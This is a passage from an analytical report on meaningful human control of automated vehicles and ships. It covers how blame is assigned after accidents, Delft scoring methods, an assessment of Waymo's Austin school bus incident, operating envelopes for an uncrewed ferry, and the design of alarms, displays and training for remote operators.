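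They deliberately leave these questions open because the answers depend on the setting. For example, a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a shop robot. People may also agree on the condition but disagree about which values it should protect.

Accounts differ on whether a system that responds to bad reasons can be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly culpable. Veluwenkamp identifies an ambiguity in current accounts, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a stricter position, under which a system must respond to reasons that really justify an action, not just to whatever motivates the person in charge.

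Suppose a robotaxi company programmed its cars to pass stopped school buses to save time. On the first view, the company has meaningful control and is to blame for misusing it, while on the stricter view the cars are not under meaningful control. The first view seems better for assigning responsibility, because a company shouldn't be able to escape blame by arguing that its bad motives meant it had no control. But it also means that meaningful human control does not guarantee safe or decent behaviour, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept.

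Courts have long been able to apply a vague standard, "reasonable care", because they have many past cases to guide them. Meaningful human control is also vague but has few such cases. Calvert and other researchers have proposed more specific operational principles. Until companies and regulators agree on similar principles, a company can claim to have meaningful human control and outsiders will have little to check the claim against.

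### Why the nearest person gets the blame

Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people tend to blame the human closest to an accident, even if that person had little control. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Her main road example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. But news coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had looked down shortly before the crash and may have been watching a television programme. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never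 charged the company.

Elish argues that investigators and reporters concentrate on operators' mistakes in such cases and neglect the people who designed the job. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, headlines blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored a recurring fault.

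She also shows how official definitions can leave only the operator to blame. Under the certification rules she describes, an aircraft's autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the aircraft then crashes, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure appears to be the pilot's. Remote assistance could produce the same result. In Austin, the car stopped, sent the operator a question and acted on the answer. A company that defined this as correct behaviour would find only the operator's error, however misleading the question or the picture had been.

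Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The technicians operating it could not see that anything was wrong, and the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already identified the manufacturer as responsible. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of being blamed when an accident gets immediate publicity.

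*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study by Li and others in which participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when the car was autonomous than when a person was driving. But it also cites research in which people assigned responsibility to the occupants of fully automated vehicles, who had no direct control.

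Remote operators are less visible than safety drivers, which may protect them from public blame. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the company's driverless permits, and the contractors in Arizona stayed anonymous. But employers can still discipline or dismiss remote operators, and outsiders would seldom find out.

An experiment suggests that overseers may not shift responsibility to developers even when software limits what they can do. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations, with six possible actions in each. A support system restricted the available actions and was sometimes wrong. The restriction did not change how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI or its developer. The study measured opinions, so it cannot show who deserved the blame, but it gives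 some support to Elish's concern.

Operators can suffer even if nobody accuses them of wrongdoing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes research on remote drone operators who felt they had failed morally, although they had broken no rule and were not formally responsible for the outcome. Missing or contradictory information from the ground can leave them feeling powerless when they most need to act.

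The tracing condition is compatible with Elish's argument, because it requires a person who understands the system as well as their own responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that it may be unfair to hold someone responsible who lacked the relevant knowledge and control, and that such a claim may be hard to enforce in court. Applied properly, the condition protects an unprepared operator. The danger is that a company will satisfy it only on paper by naming an operator, and that a court or the public will accept this without checking what the operator understood.

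### Someone who could have understood

The tracing condition is mainly about understanding a system in general, but an operator who knows a vehicle very well can still misread a particular scene. Research on sensemaking helps address such misreadings by showing what a person needs in order to understand a situation in the time available.

An investigator can ask which cues were on the screen, what frame the vehicle's request suggested, and whether the operator had trained for anything similar. Showing that the correct information was somewhere on the display isn't enough. The Watchkeeper display, for example, showed the correct alert, but its design and the crew's training made the alert easy to miss.

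To judge whether an operator is responsible for a mistake, an investigator could show other trained operators the same pictures and question, without telling them what happened next. If most made the same mistake, it would be hard to hold the original operator responsible, and the investigator should then look at whoever designed the question, chose the pictures or set the time limit. If nearly all answered correctly, the original operator would have more to explain, although fatigue or a heavy workload that day might still excuse the mistake.

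This fits the "just culture" that Johnsen and Park recommend from European aviation, under which employers do not punish front-line staff for actions consistent with their training and experience, but do not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. To apply that standard to the agent who answered "No" in Austin, investigators would need the agent's training record as well as the pictures on the screen.

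## Testing whether control is meaningful

The agent's training record and screen would help investigators judge one person, but to judge whether the whole service was under meaningful human control, an assessor also has to consider the people who wrote the car's question, ran the service and regulated it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have been working on ways to do this since 2017, and they treat control as a matter of degree. Suryana predicts in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

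### Calvert's principles and framework

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, derived nine principles from research on weapons, driving, healthcare and related ideas about responsible technology. Two are the tracking and tracing conditions. The table lists the other seven, each with an example question an assessor could ask about a remote operation centre. The wording of the questions is not Calvert's.

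| Principle | Example for remote operation |
|---|---|
| Separate people close to the operation from those further away | Who answers the car, and who decided what it would ask? |
| Look at the whole system and its parts | Has anyone tested the software, the screen and the operator together? |
| Assess both the design and the running service | Do the operators' real answers match what the designers expected? |
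| Keep improving people and technology | Does a wrong answer lead to new training or a software update? |
| Involve a wide range of people | Did school districts and bus drivers have a say? |
| Make shared roles clear | Does the operator know whether they are advising or authorising? |
| Provide backups | What happens if the operator is wrong? |

The framework is a diagram with the technology and its user at the centre. Calvert places a remote controller or supervisor beside them, on the boundary between direct and distant influence. The designers, the people who train users, and the technology's operating environment are further out, and government, regulators and society are on the outside.

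An assessor first fills in these groups for a particular service, then works out who can control the vehicle directly and who influences it from a distance. Next, the assessor traces the chain of control to people with the necessary knowledge and ability. The assessor must also specify whose reasons the vehicle should respond to and how lessons from its behaviour reach those who can change it.

The framework's diagram is useful for finding gaps, but completing it doesn't prove that control works. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because the relevant reasons have to be defined and checked for each system. The framework can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. For example, Calvert counts a remote supervisor as a possible backup, but in Austin the car had already stopped by itself, and the remote agent's answer undid that precaution.

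### The Delft scoring method

An earlier Delft method gives tracing a number. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, introduced it as the "evaluation cascade", and Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, explain how it works. An assessor uses a six-point scale, with 5 as the top score, for four aspects of control:

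- **Operational control:** how far somebody or something is controlling the vehicle.
- **Involvement:** how far a human takes part.
- **Understanding:** how well that person understands the system and can use it.
- **Responsibility:** how well they understand their own moral responsibility for it.

The assessor scores each person on each aspect and keeps the highest score for that aspect. The result then passes down the list, and can fall but never rise:

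running score = the lower of (previous running score, highest score for this aspect)

In Santoni de Sio and colleagues' example, a car that can drive itself or hand over to a driver scored 5 out of 5 for operational control and 4 for involvement, but only 2 for understanding and 2 for responsibility, so its final score was 2. It was easy to establish who or what was controlling the car, but nobody understood the system or their own responsibility well.

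The calculation can take the highest score for understanding from one person and the highest score for responsibility from another, but the tracing condition requires the same person to have both understanding and responsibility. A stricter version would take the lower of each person's two scores, then use the highest of these.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues expect policymakers and engineers to do the scoring, which they describe as subjective. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Automated Vehicles*, want governments and regulators to lead a related exercise based on diagrams, working with manufacturers and drivers' organisations. The group would discuss what-if scenarios and who would be responsible in each. After an incident, investigators could compare what happened with what the group had agreed.

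The final score depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. An assessor can check whether an operator passed a course, but has to estimate how well the operator understands the software. In the example above, an assessor who gave 4 instead of 2 for both understanding and responsibility would have doubled the score. A company scoring itself has a reason to be generous. It would be better for several independent assessors to score the same service separately and publish their evidence along with the range of their scores.

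### Testing whether the vehicle responds to reasons

The cascade covers only tracing. To assess tracking, researchers can change the reasons for an action and see whether the vehicle's behaviour changes too. *CARE-Drive* (2026) uses this method to test whether explicit human reasons systematically affect the decisions of driving software built on models that interpret images and text.

*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores each path a car could take by how well it fits the reasons of the people affected. Each person's reasons have a weight, and the calculation discourages weightings that ignore anyone. But the path with the highest total score broke traffic rules. The result depends on the weights, so somebody still has to decide whose reasons matter most.

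A test of remote assistance could use two versions of the same school bus scene, one with the lights flashing and stop arms out, and one without. The car and a trained operator would handle each version together, because testing the software alone could miss a mistake like the one in Austin. If the car drove on in both versions, it would have failed to respond to the reason for stopping.

### Twenty-four drivers in a simulator

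*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared what drivers did with how much control they felt they had. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were students and researchers at Delft. They wore virtual-reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a country road, overtaking slower traffic, and participants could steer but not brake.

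Each participant drove once manually and eight times with automation, four times in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steer together, and the driver feels the automation's pull through the wheel. In traded control, the automation steers alone until the driver turns the wheel firmly enough to take over completely. The automation starts to take back control about a second after the driver lets go. At some point in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would hit them unless the driver intervened.

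After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. Five came from properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed for systems under such control. The other two covered safety and trust. The researchers also calculated nine measures of behaviour, such as reaction time, steering force and "conflict", meaning how hard the driver and the automation pulled against each other.

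With shared control, drivers reacted faster, applied less peak force, intervened more often and kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist. But the study detected reactions and counted takeovers differently in the two modes, so some of the difference may come from the measurement.

The links between behaviour and feelings were weaker. George and colleagues had predicted 15, but the data supported only one. The more conflict there was in the steering, the less drivers felt that the car understood them (p = 0.001). Another link was statistically significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction, as drivers who reacted more slowly felt *more* in control (p = 0.014), possibly because a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge. With 15 tests, a common correction for chance findings would require a p-value of about 0.003, which only the conflict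 result meets.

People can also feel in control without having it. The car followed a fixed path whatever the drivers intended, yet some felt understood when it happened to do what they wanted. Drivers reported feeling responsible in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them they were. A company could probably get equally high responsibility ratings from its remote operators by firmly telling them they are responsible.

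### What carries over to remote operators

George and colleagues suggest using their approach to assess remote operators as well as drivers. They warn that if the automation is badly designed, such a test may measure how well people cope with it rather than how competent they are.

The general approach carries over well to remote operation. A centre could stage a silent failure, record what operators do, and ask them afterwards how much control they had. The specific results carry over much less, because the participants watched one car continuously and felt its steering at once, whereas an operator in a pool joins a scene partway through and has no wheel. Even for a remote driver with a force-feedback wheel, latency could create conflict unrelated to any disagreement about where to go.

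Remote assistance needs its own measures of behaviour. Researchers could record how often the car rejects an operator's advice, how often operators change their advice after seeing a replay, and whether they can predict how the car will respond to their advice. An operator who feels in control but wrongly predicts the car's response probably has less control than they think.

### Measuring situation awareness

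George and colleagues recognise that situation awareness affects a person's ability to control a vehicle, but they left out questions about it to spare their participants a longer survey. Researchers mostly measure situation awareness by freezing the scene, asking for ratings or tracking people's eyes.

Mica Endsley developed the best-known freezing technique in the late 1980s. Researchers stop and blank the simulator at an unpredictable moment, ask the participant questions, and check the answers against the simulator's records. For a school bus, they might ask one question for each of Endsley's three levels: whether the stop arms were out, whether the car had to wait, and what the car would do after a "No".

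The answers are easy to score, but a freeze interrupts the task and isn't possible with a real vehicle in traffic. The freeze also tests memory. An operator who can find a ship's speed on the display in half a second may not bother to remember it, and will look unaware when the screen goes blank. Francis Durso and colleagues addressed this by leaving the display on and timing the answers, since an operator who understands the scene should answer faster. But the question can draw the operator's attention to something they had missed.

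Ratings are cheaper and work during real operations. In a common version from 1990, people rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much they had to give and how well they understood it:

awareness = understanding − (attention demanded − attention available)

Operators can't reliably rate their own understanding because they don't know what they have missed. An operator who never noticed a stop arm has no reason to give a low rating. The Watchkeeper crew would probably have rated their understanding highly in the seconds before they cut the engine. An expert observer can rate it instead, but sees only what the operator does and has to guess what the operator understands.

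Eye tracking records where people look, for how long and in what order, without interrupting them. It can show that an operator never looked at the stop arms, but not whether an operator who did look understood them. In a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans failed to report a picture of a gorilla in the scans, and 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. People can also notice a flashing light from the corner of their eye, and a tracker would not record that they had noticed it.

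Combining these methods helps to find the cause of a problem. If operators answer wrongly without looking at the stop arms, the screen layout may be at fault. If they look and still answer wrongly, the picture may be too poor, the question confusing or the training inadequate.

### Assessing the Austin school bus event

The Austin event shows how much an assessor can determine without most of this evidence. The table lists what four groups had available before the agent answered "No" and the car passed the bus. "Unknown" means that the information is not in NTSB's preliminary account.

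| | Information | Ability | Authority | Time | Understanding of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Unknown what pictures they saw | Unknown how well they were trained | Could release the car; unknown whether they could keep it waiting | The car was stopped; any speed target is unknown | Unknown whether they knew "No" would send the car past |
| Software designers | Earlier software fault with buses; unknown whether they knew the agents' error rate | Could reword the question or require a second answer | Unknown | 56 days after the November update | Presumably knew how the car used answers; unknown whether they knew how agents read the question |
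| Waymo's managers | Complaints from the school district and a federal investigation | Could restrict where and when cars ran | Yes | 53 days after the district asked for a suspension | Unknown whether they saw agents' answers as a risk |
| NHTSA | Its own investigation and Waymo's recall filing | Could question Waymo about its fix | Could press for a recall, but not overrule an agent | 87 days after opening its investigation | Unknown how much it knew about the agents' role |

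**Tracking.** The car and the agent together failed to respond to the flashing lights, the stop arms and the law. One failure doesn't show whether the service as a whole met the tracking condition, because no system is perfectly reliable. But Shepardson reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings before the December recall, which suggests that Waymo's service did not respond reliably to school buses. An assessor who knew how many buses its cars had stopped for correctly could judge how serious the problem was.

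School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) came out two days after NTSB released its account, which reported that the agent had answered wrongly but did not determine a probable cause. If the agent could see the stop arms clearly, could ask for more time and knew what "No" would do, they had real control and made a serious mistake. If the picture was unclear and the screen offered only "Yes" and "No", they had authority over the car but too little information to use it well.

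The designers' position depends on what they knew about the agents' mistakes and whom they considered responsible for them. The next table uses invented scores to show how different findings would change the tracing score. Each pair gives understanding first and responsibility second. Operational control is 5 and involvement is 4 throughout.

| What investigators might find | Agent | Designers | Delft score | Stricter score |
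|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knew what the answer would do and accepted responsibility for it | 4, 4 | 4, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The agent thought they were labelling a picture, but the designers knew the risk and accepted responsibility | 1, 2 | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The designers knew the risk but left responsibility to the agent, who did not know what the car would do | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody had studied how agents answered questions about buses | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

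The original method gives the same score in the first three cases, although the agent is responsible in the first, the designers in the second and nobody in the third. Only the stricter version detects the third case. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that the people involved acted well. In the second case, the service meets the tracing condition because the designers knew about a danger to children and let the cars run anyway.

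The evidence about the managers depends less on what the agent saw. Waymo's managers knew that its cars had repeatedly passed school buses, had the authority to keep the cars off the roads at pick-up times, and had weeks to decide. They may reasonably have hoped that the November update would solve the problem, but the violations continued. They therefore had enough control to prevent the event even if the agent was careless. Their decision to keep the cars running would look more defensible if Waymo's records showed that agents almost never got this question wrong, and less defensible if the managers had never checked.

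NHTSA, the regulator, knew about the earlier passings but could not have corrected an individual answer on a given morning. Its share of responsibility depends on what Waymo had told it. If NHTSA knew that the cars consulted people about school buses, it could have asked how often those people were wrong. If it knew only about the software fault, it was investigating only part of the system, and an assessor would want to know why Waymo had not described the rest.

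The assessment should also continue after the event, since Calvert's principles include learning from failures. A Waymo car illegally passed another Austin school bus on 25 March while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. If an agent again answered a car's question wrongly, Waymo would have to explain what it had changed in the ten weeks since January. If the car acted without asking an agent, improving the questions that cars send to agents would not have prevented the illegal pass.

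## Designing the operating limits and the control room

Designers decide in advance which situations the vehicle will handle without human help, when it will alert a remote operator and what the operator will see. Good design decisions can prevent problems that the operator would otherwise have only seconds to solve.

### The operational envelope

In 2020, the Norwegian researchers Kay Fjørtoft and Ørnulf Rødseth proposed that designers of autonomous ships write an operational envelope, which defines the conditions in which a ship may operate and the duties of human and automation in each. Carmakers use a similar list, the operational design domain, to set out where, when and in what weather an automated system may drive, but that list does not include human duties. An envelope might allow a ship into fog, for example, only while an operator is watching it.

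To build an envelope, designers list the situations the vessel could meet, including faults, and assign each to the automation, a person or both. They then set the longest time a person may take to respond and choose a fallback in case nobody does. If the vessel cannot stay safe on its own for that long, the designers have to speed up the operator's response, extend the time the vessel can stay safe alone or keep it out of that situation.

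The vehicle also has to recognise which situation it is in. Pulling over is a suitable response to a minor side impact, but Cruise's car did it with a person underneath. A longer list of situations would not have helped unless the car could tell them apart.

### A small ferry in Florø

*New Design Solutions and Procedures for Ensuring Meaningful Human Control* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan for operating a battery-powered ferry for up to 25 passengers in the Norwegian town of Florø. The ferry would travel 2.6 km between the town centre and an offshore supply base at 5 to 6 knots, with no crew aboard. A safety supervisor on land would respond to alarms and, in an emergency, go out to the ferry by boat and take over with a joystick. A second person would stay in the remote operation centre to talk to passengers and call the emergency services.

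The plan includes four minimal risk conditions: staying at the quay, heading for the closest quay, holding position with the thrusters and dropping an anchor. The table presents the plan as a small operating envelope. The response times are invented, because Thieme and colleagues say only that the supervisor can arrive "within minutes" and that a centre needs agreed times. The seven-minute figure assumes the supervisor takes two minutes to cast off from one end of the route, travels to the other end at 20 knots and takes just under a minute to board.

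| Situation | What the ferry does | What people do | Time allowed | If nobody responds in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather before departure | Stays at the quay | Remote crew inform passengers | No limit | Stays at the quay |
| Normal crossing | Steers, keeps a lookout and docks | Supervisor answers alarms and calls | 1 minute | Finishes the crossing and stays at the quay |
| Passenger falls ill | Heads for the closest quay | Remote crew talk to passengers and call an ambulance | 30 seconds | Continues to the quay |
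| Navigation system fails | Holds its position | Supervisor boards, then steers or tows the ferry | 7 minutes | Keeps holding position, or anchors |
| All power fails | Drops its anchor | Supervisor tows the ferry | 7 minutes | Stays at anchor |
| Fire | Holds position or anchors, and starts fighting the fire | Supervisor helps passengers; remote crew call firefighters | 7 minutes | No safe fallback |

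The exercise is worth doing because it can expose gaps like the one in the last row. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that in a fire or a sinking, the ferry may be unable to reach any of its minimal risk conditions. It would carry no life raft, rescue boat or evacuation system. Its designers rely on separate hull compartments and foam to keep it afloat, and on the supervisor to get people ashore.

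Foam does not protect passengers from smoke. If the cabin became unbearable after four minutes, a supervisor who took seven would arrive too late. Basing the boat halfway along the route would cut the response to about five minutes, which is still too long. Sailing from the middle of the route to the closest quay would take at least seven minutes. A better screen in the control room would save only a few seconds. The ferry would therefore need a fire system that gives passengers more time, a way for them to leave, or somebody on board.

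The envelope should also cover staffing. Thieme and colleagues say that two people for one ferry is not commercially attractive, and they expect the same staff to eventually support several ferries. But once the supervisor has gone out to one ferry, nobody can reach a second within seven minutes. The envelope should therefore require the second ferry to stay at its quay, or finish its crossing and wait, until the supervisor is free.

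### Metros and hospital carts

Driverless metros run within narrow operating limits. Fences and platform doors close off the track, so the control room deals mainly with ill passengers, jammed doors and broken trains. The closed track is also a major reason for the lack of reported serious accidents, and the same automation would be much less safe on an open street.

Narrow limits also cost money. Before Paris introduced driverless trains on Line 1 in 2011, it had to fit platform doors at all 25 stations of a line that opened in 1900. Few cities could make comparable changes to their roads.

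Stopping a train is usually safe, but the passengers may not stay on board. In July 2014, two failures a few days apart halted Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain for hours. Some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track, which made it dangerous to restart the trains. Staff had to go out to the trains and the track. The operating envelope for a passenger vehicle therefore has to include how long people can reasonably be expected to wait, as well as how long the vehicle can stay stopped there.

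The automated carts at St. Olav's Hospital in Trondheim are an easier case, because they carry no passengers and a stopped cart is mostly a nuisance. But about six times a week, someone has to fit a new part to one of the carts after an emergency stop, so the hospital still depends on people who can reach a cart quickly.

### Task analysis and predicted errors

Defining an envelope assigns a job to a person but does not show whether they can do it. Designers check this with task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and identifies what each step requires. Thieme and colleagues used a version that analyses the ferry, the supervisor and the remote centre side by side. They split each task until every part was either gathering information, making a decision or taking an action. They also marked the points where one party waits for another, because a missing message there can delay the whole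 response.

The result is a six-step emergency procedure. The ferry detects a problem, raises the alarm and enters a minimal risk condition. While the supervisor travels to the ferry, the remote crew talk to the passengers and tell the supervisor what they learn. The supervisor boards and checks the damage, brings the ferry ashore and helps people off. For each step, the procedure lists the information that each party needs. For instance, the ferry's fire sensors must report where the fire is and how severe it is, so that the supervisor can decide where to board. Thieme and colleagues developed the procedure on paper with the project's partners and have not shown that real crews can follow it.

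Designers can use the same list of tasks to predict mistakes. For a thesis chapter on remote control centres for uncrewed ships, Lynch broke an environmental survey mission into small tasks and applied the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA). For each task, an analyst identifies credible errors, such as skipping a check, misreading a value, choosing the wrong vessel or sending an incomplete message. The analyst then records each error's consequence, likelihood and seriousness, whether a later step would reveal it, and how a different design could prevent it.

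On the Florø ferry, for example, the remote crew would have to check that the anchor was holding. If they forgot, the ferry could drift towards rocks. The crew might notice the drift on the map, but only if they happened to look, so a designer could add an alarm for unexpected movement before an accident happens.

In the 1990s, Chris Baber and Neville Stanton compared predictions of this kind with the mistakes people made at ticket machines on the London Underground, and found that they had predicted most of the mistakes. A ticket machine is much simpler than a control room, where errors depend on what else is happening. Analysts using the method consider tasks one at a time, so they could easily miss a problem like the Watchkeeper crash, in which several reasonable steps combined to bring down a drone.

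*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes an alternative that starts from commands. An analyst asks whether a command could cause harm if given unnecessarily, too early, too late or not at all. In one such analysis of autonomous ships, analysts identified about 51% more hazardous scenarios arising from decision-making when an operator was controlling a ship than when supervising it. This figure does not measure how often operators make mistakes.

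The order of the work matters too. In *Designing HMI for remote operation of urban autonomous ferries with CRIOP*, Park, Alsos and colleagues (2025) describe designing the interface for the Stockholm ferry *Estelle* before anyone had clearly defined the operator's role. They managed to install it on board, and after the ferry had been in service for more than a year, they held a workshop using CRIOP, a Norwegian method in which people walk through scenarios to find weaknesses in a control room. The participants concluded that moving the operator ashore would require a comprehensive task analysis. An earlier analysis would probably have been cheaper, but designers of a new kind of vehicle often have no existing job to analyse.

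### Alarm rules

Alarm design is one area where task analysis brings quick benefits. On 24 July 1994, an explosion injured 26 people at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. They could not have understood each alarm, let alone acted on it.

EEMUA 191, the industrial guide behind the limit of one alarm every ten minutes, rates up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable, and more than 100 as clearly excessive. It recommends that about 5% of alarms have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, so that a high-priority alarm still stands out. Above all, every alarm should require the operator to do something, and messages that need no action should go in a log or on a status display.

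If the Florø ferry lost all power, separate alarms could report the dead thrusters, the navigation fault, the failed lights and the released anchor. The operator needs only one alarm, stating that the ferry has lost power, is at anchor and needs a tow. The software can hold back the others because the same fault caused them, as long as the operator can still open them. But if it groups alarms wrongly, it could hide a second fault, such as a fire that caused the power cut. Designers therefore have to test combinations of faults as well as single ones.

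The open-access book *Safety by Design* (2026) has a chapter on alarm management. It lists alarm overload among the recurring causes of accidents in automated and remote operations, alongside poorly chosen system boundaries, fragmented automation and organisations that leave operators unprepared. This grouping seems right, because an alarm flood usually starts with many teams each adding a few sensible alarms, so somebody has to be responsible for the total number.

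### Testing a remote assistance desk

Testing a prototype with participants can reveal problems that its designers missed. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) tested a desk with six monitors and a touchscreen on 34 engineering graduates. Each participant handled three kinds of request from a simulated shuttle. They confirmed that it could go on after reflections in a puddle had confused its software, plotted a path around a parked vehicle, and picked a new route to avoid a closed road.

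To simulate other work, the researchers played participants a digit every five seconds and asked whether it matched the previous one or, in a harder version, the one before that. The table gives averages across the three kinds of request.

| | No extra task | Easier digit task | Harder digit task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept a request | 7.0 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| Time to resolve it after that | 43 seconds | 41 seconds | 47 seconds |
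| Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

Participants resolved requests more slowly with the harder digit task than with the easier one, and felt they understood the scene less well. They gave the desk 76 out of 100 for usability, a good score. Schrank and colleagues conclude that a remote operator preferably should not have to look after passengers while assisting a vehicle.

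Everyone handled the requests without digits first, so practice may explain why they were slightly faster with the easier digit task than with no digits. It could also hide some of the harm that the harder task did.

The study also measured participants' speed and opinions more than their judgement. The requests were routine, the experimenter had already guided participants through each of them, and the screen suggested the type of action to take. The correct response to the puddle was always to let the shuttle continue, so an operator who approved everything without looking would have done very well, but would have done very badly if the obstacle had been a school bus. A stricter test would include scenes where the shuttle should stay stopped, and would compare the desk with a rival design.

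### How much to show

The equipment that crews already use can work poorly in a remote centre, although it is an obvious starting point for designers. In a 2018 study, participants who monitored six cargo ships from shore with ordinary charts, radar and camera screens understood less, took longer to decide and relied too readily on the automation. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) includes this study in a review of eight maritime experiments and surveys. Operators ashore can check a screen only against other screens, not by looking out of the window as an officer on a bridge can.

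*Advancing maritime technology* (2024) tested whether a sparse display, which leaves less to search through, works better for 16 marine engineers monitoring a simulated engine room. One display showed every reading, grouped by system. The other showed only the most important readings, and the engineers had to click to see the rest. Each engineer completed four sessions of nine and a half minutes, with two faults in each. The researchers sometimes blanked the screen to ask about the engine's condition.

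In the two easier sessions, the displays produced no significant difference in understanding, speed or the number of faults detected. In the two harder sessions, engineers did better on all three with the full display. They noticed a worn cooling-water pump and a blocked turbocharger filter sooner and more often. Engineers said the work demanded more attention with the sparse display.

The paper nevertheless calls the sparse display promising, because the engineers did about as well with it in the easier sessions. This is generous, since sixteen people are too few to establish that two displays are equally good, and an operator most needs help when the work is hard. In the easier sessions, engineers using the sparse display remembered individual readings more accurately but were more likely to miss that a reading had changed.

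Clicking was probably a large part of the problem. The researchers expected engineers to open the extra readings only occasionally, but most did so continually and concentrated on the area around the mouse pointer. The experiment compared a full display with a sparse one that also gave people extra work, so it does not show how many readings an operator needs. To separate the effect of hiding readings from the effect of clicking, researchers could add a third display that shows the hidden readings automatically when they become relevant.

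Nine of the engineers volunteered that the full display had about the right amount of information, and one complained of overload. But these were trained people looking at one engine room, and someone watching six ships would have six times as much to follow.

### Explaining what the automation is doing

Automation transparency is the degree to which an operator can see what the automation has detected, what it will do next and how uncertain its estimates are. A ship with transparent automation might display the vessels it has detected, its planned course, the rule that requires it to give way and the uncertainty in its estimates. A remote operator could then notice, before the ship turns, that it has failed to detect a canoe.

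Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies related to transparency on autonomous ships, published between 2015 and March 2025. They found that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. This is not necessarily a failing, because an operator who learns that the software's output is uncertain ought to trust it less. Designers should want operators to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, and a higher average trust score does not show that they can do either. Zhang and colleagues also warn that many transparency guidelines rest on experience and opinion, and that few researchers have tested them.

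More explanation also gives operators more to read. Saghafian and colleagues describe a 2025 simulator experiment by Madsen and others, in which nautical students and licensed navigators used a collision-avoidance system with added layers of explanation. Participants liked the added layers, which helped them understand the situation, especially what would happen next. But with too much explanation, some became passive and left the decisions to the system. An operator who has read a detailed argument for turning to starboard may feel that the decision has already been made.

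Zhang and colleagues treat overload as a serious problem. They cite a plan in which one operator inspects six ships for ten minutes each per hour, leaving each ship unwatched for 50 minutes at a time. They doubt this can work, because existing displays barely support monitoring one ship. They propose software that estimates the operator's workload and adjusts the detail and timing of its explanations. It might give the full reasoning when conditions are calm, but only the hazard and the available actions in an emergency.

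The proposal makes sense, but it is an untested framework. The software would have to detect correctly when an operator was overloaded. It might do this from slow responses, though an operator who responds slowly might be thinking carefully. A display that rearranges itself could also confuse an operator who has learned where to find each reading. It would be safer to keep the essential readings in fixed places and vary only the explanations around them.

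### Training and team roles

A good display helps only if operators know how the system behind it works. Saghafian and colleagues describe a survey of 69 Swedish maritime pilots, who board ships to guide them through difficult waters. The pilots used and valued a portable device that predicts the ship's course. But many had taught themselves to use it, and they struggled to tell when a sensor was wrong. Younger and less experienced pilots trusted the device more.

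This suggests that training should cover the system's failures as well as its controls. Trainers could feed an operator a false position, a frozen video or a forecast that doesn't match the waves, then ask what the automation will do next. Lynch's training and design principles similarly call for realistic expectations of the automation, support in supervising it, ways to handle large amounts of digital information, and practice in dealing with faults and recovering the vessel. The Watchkeeper crew's simulator covered so few faults that even a conscientious crew would have met most faults for the first time in the air.

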